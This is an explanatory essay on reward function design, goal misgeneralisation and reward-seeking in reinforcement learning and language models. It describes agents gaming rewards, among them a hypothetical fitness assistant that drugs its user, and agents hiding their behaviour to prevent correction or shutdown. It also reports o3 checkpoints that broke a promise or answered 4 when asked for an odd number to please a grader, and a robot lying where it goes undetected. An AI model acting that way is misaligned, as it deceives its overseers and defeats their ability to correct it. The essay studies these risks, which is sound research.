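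In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. An early version of the reward increased with the distance between the fingertips and the object, which encouraged the hand to keep away. A revision replaced this with a term that rises as the fingers get closer. Other revisions changed a constant and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by the tasks' own designers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The comparison favoured the designers in one respect, because they had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit their own rewards. With Eureka's rewards and a curriculum of easier tasks, a simulated hand also learned to spin a pen.

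An existing fitness function can be hard to learn from when used as the reward, because it often registers only success and a beginner may never succeed. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R²E* on a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Learners rewarded only for success scored 0 out of 1, while those with the designers' reward scored 0.12 and those with Eureka's scored 0.38.

Chang and colleagues also address a weakness in Eureka's search. Each round builds on the best reward from the round before, so one bad round can lose earlier progress. Their system keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives a language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining good rewards. Early rounds favour the unusual proposals.

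On a scale where the designers' rewards score 1 and a reward for success alone scores 0, their system averaged 2.49 over six tasks and Eureka averaged 1.46. Much of the difference comes from the cabinet task, where their robot opened the cabinet every time. Their system scored 8.1 on this task because the designers' reward did so badly there. Without it, the averages would be 1.36 and 1.13, still an improvement but a much smaller one.

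*MLREF* saves parts of reward functions instead of whole ones, and weights each part by the language model's assessment of it and by how closely its reward tracked performance during training. If every candidate in a round does much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to its earlier collection. It had the highest average scores, 25.2% above the best competing method in one group of tasks and 6.6% in the other, but it came first on only six of the 17 tasks.

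Replacing the language model reduced performance more than removing any part of the method. Performance on three tasks fell to 41% of the full system's with the older GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and to 73% without the collection of parts. The simplified versions also often chose rewards that did well during the search but worse in the final test, a mild case of a search exploiting errors in its score.

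Researchers now use Eureka's loop as a standard point of comparison. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a small version with GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidates. The approach is also used outside robotics. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) uses it to design rewards for routing data between satellites and scores each policy by the simulated network's performance.

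### Automating the score

A reward function can run without errors and produce a high score even when the agent does not do the task as intended. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists faithfulness to the original instruction as a separate requirement from working code. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid robot that had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package. The fitness function counted this as a success, and the statistics that Eureka sends back to the language model did not reveal the problem.

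The Reward Design Agent (RDA) has a model watch videos of the robot. It splits the instruction into smaller tasks, rates each one from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. In one round, the robot moved the package by leaning on it with its chest. RDA then multiplied the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the robot earned nothing for pushing unless both hands were on the package.

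On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the designers' rewards. Its success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, Eureka followed the instructions nearly as well as RDA, so watching the robot seems to matter most when there are many ways to succeed. However, the final scores came from GPT-4.1, while GPT-5 watched the robot during the search. Two models from one company may make the same mistakes, so ratings by people would be better evidence.

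The score can also come from comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted racing agents that would win and be good sports, which is easy to recognise but hard to measure. A language model writes the rewards, and a second model compares the trained agents in pairs to produce a ranking. After each round, a person comments on the best agent, and the comments go into the next request for rewards.

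Training one production-quality agent for this game takes about ten days, so the researchers discard poor rewards before training. They check each new reward against the preferences collected so far. If it agrees with P of N comparisons, its alignment score is (2P − N)/N, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. A reward that agrees with 45 of 60 comparisons scores 0.5.

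The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racer, whose reward took experts a long time to design. The test used one car on one track, and all the human comments came from one of the researchers. Even so, the result is good evidence that a few human remarks about behaviour can replace much of the work of writing a reward.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also do without the remarks. They criticise Eureka because it cannot define good performance for itself. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes a description of the machine and the task and uses a language model to write both the rewards and the measures for judging them. It did about as well as Eureka or better, although the average candidate reward failed and finding good ones took several runs.

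In LEARN-Opt, the person contributes only a description in ordinary language. The description leaves out most of what the person wants, and the language model fills the gaps with what it learned from human writing. That should work well for familiar machines. But if the model misinterprets the description, the same mistake can enter both the reward and the measure used to evaluate it, and the search will then appear to have succeeded.

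### Rewards that a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can check the result directly. A program can run code on test cases and give a reward of 1 if every answer is right. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the ones before.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way. Silver and Sutton (2025) recount in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another hundred million by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No team of mathematicians could have marked a hundred million proofs. The checker also accepts a valid proof that no mathematician would have thought of, whereas a human rater might reject a good idea because it looks strange.

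A proof checker is stricter than a set of tests. Code that passes 50 tests may fail on the next input, and a learner may get its reward by storing the 50 answers or by changing the tests. An accepted proof establishes the statement given to the checker, but that may not be the statement someone had in mind. If someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, a one-line proof would earn full reward.

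These mistakes are easier to find than most errors in a reward, because a mathematician can read the formal statement and a programmer can add more tests. Open-ended work has no equivalent of the proof checker. A program can count the words in an essay or check its spelling, but rewarding a learner for those things would do little to teach it to write a good one. For medical advice, the important result may come years later and depend on much besides the advice. Silver and Sutton describe a gap between closed problems with precisely defined rewards and open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

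### Rewards drawn from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, suggest getting beyond closed problems by taking rewards from measurable events in the world. They contrast these "grounded" rewards with human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its effects. An agent trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

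People can still supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, because the report measures what the recipe produced, whereas a cook who rates the recipe from reading it is prejudging it. Exam results could provide a reward for teaching a language, and measurements of strength could do so for designing a material. Silver and Sutton also list profit, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels, among many other quantities.

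They acknowledge that an agent pursuing any one of these would not do whatever its user wanted. They therefore suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user can say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

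Silver and Sutton's proposal also puts an outer loop around a learner, with the user's satisfaction as the score. A small amount of feedback could guide a great deal of learning from measurements. But Eureka tests its candidate rewards in a simulator, where a bad one does no harm and can be deleted. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the agent would act in the real world while the loop is still adjusting its reward.

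Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. That was the largest first funding round any European start-up had received.

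### If every option is bad

Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but thinks the plan for its rewards would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines the network choosing weights for 100 measurements, and calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every choice leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a clever way of choosing does not help.

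His examples include a fitness assistant that attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker and drugs the user to make them sleep longer. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why changing the weights would not be enough.

| Behaviour | Steps recorded per day | Sleep recorded per night |
|---|---|---|
| Good coaching | 9,000 | 7.5 hours |
| Shaking the tracker and drugging the user | 20,000 | 9 hours |

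Any reward that rises with both measurements favours the second behaviour, whatever the weights. The network could add the user's rating. If good coaching gets 8 out of 10 and the drugging gets 1, a large enough weight on the rating gives coaching the higher reward. But if the agent could frighten the user into giving a 10, it would again do best on every measurement by cheating.

Silver and Sutton answer problems of this kind by letting the reward change. In their version of the thought experiment in which an agent turns the whole Earth into paperclips, people show concern as the paperclips pile up, and the network changes the reward long before the agent has used up the planet. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They add that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

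They also expect some help from the agent and from the physical world. An agent that learns continually could notice that it is upsetting people and change what it does. Real experiments take time, which may limit how fast such systems can improve themselves. However, they accept that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in and may be harder to understand.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works now and will keep working for some time. If a boat goes round in circles, its designers can switch it off and edit the reward. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the edit. An agent pursuing its present reward has a reason to prevent the edit, perhaps by hiding what it is doing until nobody can switch it off. There might be earlier warnings, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but he worries that developers would train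 these away and believe they had solved the problem.

Limiting the agent to short-term goals, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a main attraction of their approach.

### How far the evidence goes

Silver and Sutton sketch the user-guided network but report no experiment on it. The nearest evidence comes from systems such as RDA and the one for Gran Turismo, where feedback corrected faulty rewards. In both, the learner had no way to influence its judge. The simulated humanoid couldn't interfere with the model that evaluated its videos, and the racing agent couldn't stop a researcher from discarding it. The results support correction by feedback under that condition, which might not hold for an agent acting in the world.

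Byrnes gives convincing ways to cheat on each signal he discusses and invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function so that he can find the flaw in it. The challenge is fair, but it does not prove that every option is bad, and some combination of measurements might be safe enough. He also says the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it. Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem does not settle the question either, because it covers only fixed proxies.

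The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Feedback can correct a reward if people notice the problem and act on it before the agent can deceive or resist them. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on a very capable agent not interfering with the feedback, but they do not explain what would prevent it from doing so. Byrnes has the better argument here, though nobody knows how capable an agent would have to be before correction failed. Researchers could start to find out by giving weaker agents a way to influence their own ratings in a simulator, and measuring whether the network corrects the reward before the agents learn to manipulate the ratings.

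## Does a learner come to want what it was rewarded for?

Even if the fruit-picking robot's reward function scores every outcome correctly and the robot cannot tamper with it, the robot may learn to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Training favours policies that earn high reward in the situations the robot meets during training, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained agent meets a new situation and competently pursues a goal that its reward does not favour. In reward hacking, by contrast, the reward function itself gives high reward to the wrong behaviour.

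Here, an agent "wants" something if it keeps bringing that thing about when its circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

### Judging a plan before trying it

An agent that plans ahead has to judge a plan before any reward for it arrives, so it relies on its learned value function. Training brings that function closer to the reward, but mainly for things the agent has tried.

A learner can fail to want something its reward function would reward, as in Steven Byrnes's example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. Suppose this person rates taking the drug at −5, while their innate reward function would give it 20. If they took it once, a learning rule that closes half the gap between rating and reward would raise the rating to −5 + 0.5 × 25 = 7.5, and they would want it next time. Because they never take it, the rating stays at −5.

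Most people would call this good judgement, but Byrnes asks readers to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function. The programmer's agent avoids what the function rewards and may even find a way to change the function.

A value function can also rate a plan too highly. The agent then tries the plan, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its rating. This works for a mistake like choosing a bad meal, but not for a plan such as copying itself out of its developers' control, because by the time the reward arrives the developers can no longer use it to correct anything.

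### The coin at the end of the level

The first controlled demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

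The learner had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated values. The critic gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the character ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, the actor had learned to go right, and neither had learned to track the coin. The experiment shows that both parts can learn something other than what a correct reward specifies. It does not directly test Byrnes's account of planning, because in this kind of learner the critic guides training but does not choose actions.

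Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them wherever they were placed.

A designer can use this remedy only after noticing which two things the training situations fail to separate. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether the reward depended on colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, with the learner in the position of the observer who tries to infer the reward.

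### Why one goal and not another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents pick up. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, and retrained many of them on a second shape. Then they gave each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

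Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and a feature that both goals shared made it harder for the agent to learn to value the new one.

In a simplified model of how this can happen, an agent scores an object by adding a weight for its shape to a weight for its colour. Training on a goal raises both weights until they add up to 10, and the shape weight rises four times as fast as the colour weight.

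| Training so far | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

After the second stage, a red ring scores 10 but a red cross scores 11.6, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it was last rewarded for. No crosses appeared in the second stage, so nothing lowered their weight. The ring's weight would have been 8 if it had been the first goal, but it is only 6.4 because red already accounted for part of the score.

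Brown and Young's own model also tracks a few hidden variables as training changes them. It predicted the preferences of agents trained in patterns it had not been fitted to. The agents were small networks in small mazes, but the results suggest that the order of training matters. This is relevant to language models because they are trained in several stages.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an extreme case in a small language model. They taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. At first the model played each about half the time. They then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy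 on the same questions when labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

The mathematics is simple if training changes only how often the model plays each character. Let wᵢ be the probability of character i, proportional to e^(ηᵢ), and rᵢ that character's average reward. The model's average reward is r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ, and gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

If Alice earns 0.6 on questions labelled A and Bob earns 0, the average is 0.3. Alice's η then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula does not include Alice's behaviour on questions labelled B.

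The researchers planted this split, so the experiment shows only that such failures are possible. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) used a less artificial flaw. Every training answer was correct, but the correct option was always A. The model learned to favour that position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of questions it had never trained on.

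### The argument from evolution

Long before these experiments, people worried about goal misgeneralisation because of an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, yet it produced people who want food, sex and company, and hardly anyone who wants as many descendants as possible. These desires used to lead to children, but people still want sex when contraception prevents pregnancy. Training on a reward might similarly produce a capable agent that wants something other than that reward.

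Hubinger and colleagues discussed the comparison with human evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Eliezer Yudkowsky has used it to argue that even a very exact training objective does not produce an agent that pursues it. He adds that modern technology separated people's desires from fitness quickly and late in the process, whereas farming had not. By analogy, a machine's behaviour could look right for a long time before its real aims became visible.

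In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope replies that evolution never acted on human values directly. It selected genes, which specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person then acquired values by learning. Training, by contrast, acts directly on the network that makes the decisions. Byrnes makes a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, matching the genome to the training code, a human lifetime to a training run, and evolution to the engineers.

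Another weakness of the contraception example is that nobody grew up in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one, as Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. People alive today learned their values in modern surroundings. The example therefore compares two separate training runs, whereas the CoinRun experiment trained an agent in one setting and tested it in another.

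Pope also argues that evolution could not have made people value fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. Selection can only favour a trait that some individuals have. Pope quotes Hubinger and colleagues, who likewise note that early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed.

Pope prefers to look at how individuals learn, since there are billions of examples and the process more closely resembles training. Someone who grew up loving dogs rarely wants a future without dogs. But people do not simply maximise reward. Pope expects most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family.

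Other critics dispute whether evolution failed. According to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, human intelligence enormously increased our species' fitness, and if such failures were common, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out. This is a fair point about results so far, but people could leave many descendants without wanting to. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* also calls the usual story about contraception misleading, and concludes that a proper analogy would suggest AIs are more likely to do what they were selected for.

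Pope goes further and says that forecasts of AI progress should not use evolution even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, and this objection seems right. Evolution is still a clear case in which strong selection for something produced agents that do not want it. But it provides little evidence about how likely this is in machine learning, where the process is different and researchers can run experiments.

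Pope's point about concepts also applies differently to language models. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and developers' intentions before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then lead it to pursue any of these.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

A learner might also come to want the reward signal itself. Ring and Orseau's idealised agents do, so they use the delusion box. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that real training does not automatically produce such agents. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

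In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms that train a policy directly, an action a taken in state s and followed by reward r changes the policy's parameters θ by

α × r × ∇ log π(a|s),

where α sets the size of the step and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward determines how much the policy changes, but the policy need not contain any representation of it.

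Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. According to Turner, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because the rewards haven't strengthened thoughts about the button. Similarly, training in a blue room would not necessarily make the robot care about blue walls. The robot might even avoid the button because pressing it could change it so that it no longer puts rubbish away, just as a person might refuse a drug that would change what they care about.

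Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching the coin. Turner also notes that evolution selected for fitness without producing people who pursue it. Yudkowsky uses the same example to support a pessimistic conclusion.

Some algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, which would soon destroy a real robot.

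The argument is convincing as a warning against assuming that every learner wants reward. Its scope is narrower than the title suggests, because a note Turner added in 2023 limits it to algorithms that learn a policy without a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that learns to predict reward and picks the plan with the highest prediction is pursuing reward as it currently predicts it. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward and training could strengthen thoughts about it, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce it.

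### Does a language model follow its grader?

An automatic process called a grader scores a model's outputs. A good grader rewards what users want, so an experimenter cannot easily tell whether the model wants to satisfy its users or its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these two motives by changing what models believed.

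The researchers wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, behaviour has moved 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. Other versions of the experiment replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with European law. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

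They applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not complete its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want tasks completed at all costs. The last column of the table below compares the two percentages by their log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which keeps differences near 0% or 100% from looking too small.

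| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked their method by training three models, each to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority for all three on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users still seemed to favour the grader slightly. The increase during o3's training was also weaker on some tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained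 to exploit faulty tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model do what its grader rewards against its developers' wishes. It does not establish that the model wants reward for its own sake, because a model might also satisfy the grader to avoid being changed, and the method does not distinguish between these motives. Turner's definition is stricter, since it requires an agent to give up the task for the reward. One late version of o3 came close to meeting it. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But the researchers picked that example for its clarity.

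Reward-seeking may be harder to remove than the CoinRun agent's mistake. In CoinRun, a designer can move the coin away from the wall. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will earn a high reward in every training situation, so more varied situations do not penalise it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* hypothesises that "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask for the behaviour that a faulty reward encourages, might slow the growth of reward-seeking but would not stop it. It also suggests that the method could backfire if the model had not noticed a conflict between its instructions and its reward.

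### When a reward sees only behaviour

In 2025 Byrnes called for a new field of "reward function design" to look for rewards that would lead a powerful agent to care about people. He thinks almost all existing rewards are flawed because they depend on what an agent does and what happens in the world, not on what the agent is thinking. He calls such rewards "behaviorist".

A reward of this kind cannot penalise a lie that nobody detects. Suppose the fruit robot gains 2 by exaggerating its harvest and loses 10 if its owner finds out. If the owner catches a fraction q of its lies, the robot gains 2 − 10q per lie on average. It loses 3 per lie in situations where it is caught half the time, so it learns to stop lying there, but it gains 1 per lie where it is caught only a tenth of the time. It can therefore earn the most reward by being honest only where the owner is likely to check. A penalty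 of 100 would deter lying at much lower rates of detection, but the robot would still gain 2 from each undetected lie.

The robot need not learn this. If the owner caught every lie during training, the robot might come to avoid lying in general, much as the CoinRun agent came to run right. Byrnes expects continued training to remove this habit, because each undetected lie would teach the robot that lying can be rewarded. Stopping the training early might preserve the habit, but the robot's aims would then depend on what it happened to experience early on, as happened in Brown and Young's mazes, and might generalise poorly to new situations.

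### A spider out of sight

Byrnes looks to people for an alternative, because most people do not harm an absent friend even when they could get away with it. He explains this by saying that human social rewards respond to thoughts. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing around them has changed.

He uses a large spider to explain how a reward could do this. Genes can build a circuit that recognises a spider in view, but they cannot directly specify what it is like to believe that one is hiding under the bed. The table gives invented rewards for three responses to seeing a spider.

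| Response | Reward responds only to sight | Reward also responds to belief |
|---|---|---|
| Keep looking | −10 | −10 |
| Close your eyes | 0 | −8 |
| Leave the room | −1 | −1 |

Closing your eyes is best under the first reward, whereas under the second you would leave. Byrnes proposes that a predictor in the brain learns which thoughts accompany a visible spider. When similar thoughts occur later, the predictor triggers a real punishment, even if no spider is in view. The learning system then treats a hidden spider as bad for as long as the punishment continues.

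But the predictor must not learn all the time. If it kept learning while your eyes were closed, thinking of a spider when nothing followed would train it to stop reacting. Byrnes suggests that a similar predictor behind compassion learns only when the senses detect another person, but still responds when the person is absent. This would keep people from gradually learning that an absent friend's suffering is harmless.

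A few artificial rewards already depend on what is inside the learner. Sorg and colleagues' bird, for example, received a penalty where its own predictions had been poor. Rewarding honesty would be much harder, because it would require detecting an intention to deceive among a network's unlabelled variables. Such a reward could also teach the network to deceive in ways the detector misses, just as penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it not to mention its shortcuts. Stopping the detector from learning in most situations, as Byrnes proposes, would not by itself prevent this, because the network would still be learning.

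The neuroscience is uncertain too. Researchers disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, partly because they define the term differently. One neuroscientist told Byrnes that the term wrongly suggests that rewards come from the environment and that brains maximise a discounted sum of them. Byrnes describes his account of social drives as hypotheses that need far more experimental data. Even if the account is right, these drives also produce status-seeking and spite, and people's compassion often fails, so copying the drives would not guarantee a kind machine.

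Byrnes's argument about lying is mainly about brain-like AI. He expects it to apply to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning rather than on their initial training to predict text. A model that learned mainly from text might pick up human attitudes to honesty along with the language. The o3 results suggest that further reinforcement learning can weaken the influence of these attitudes, but they don't show how much training would override them.
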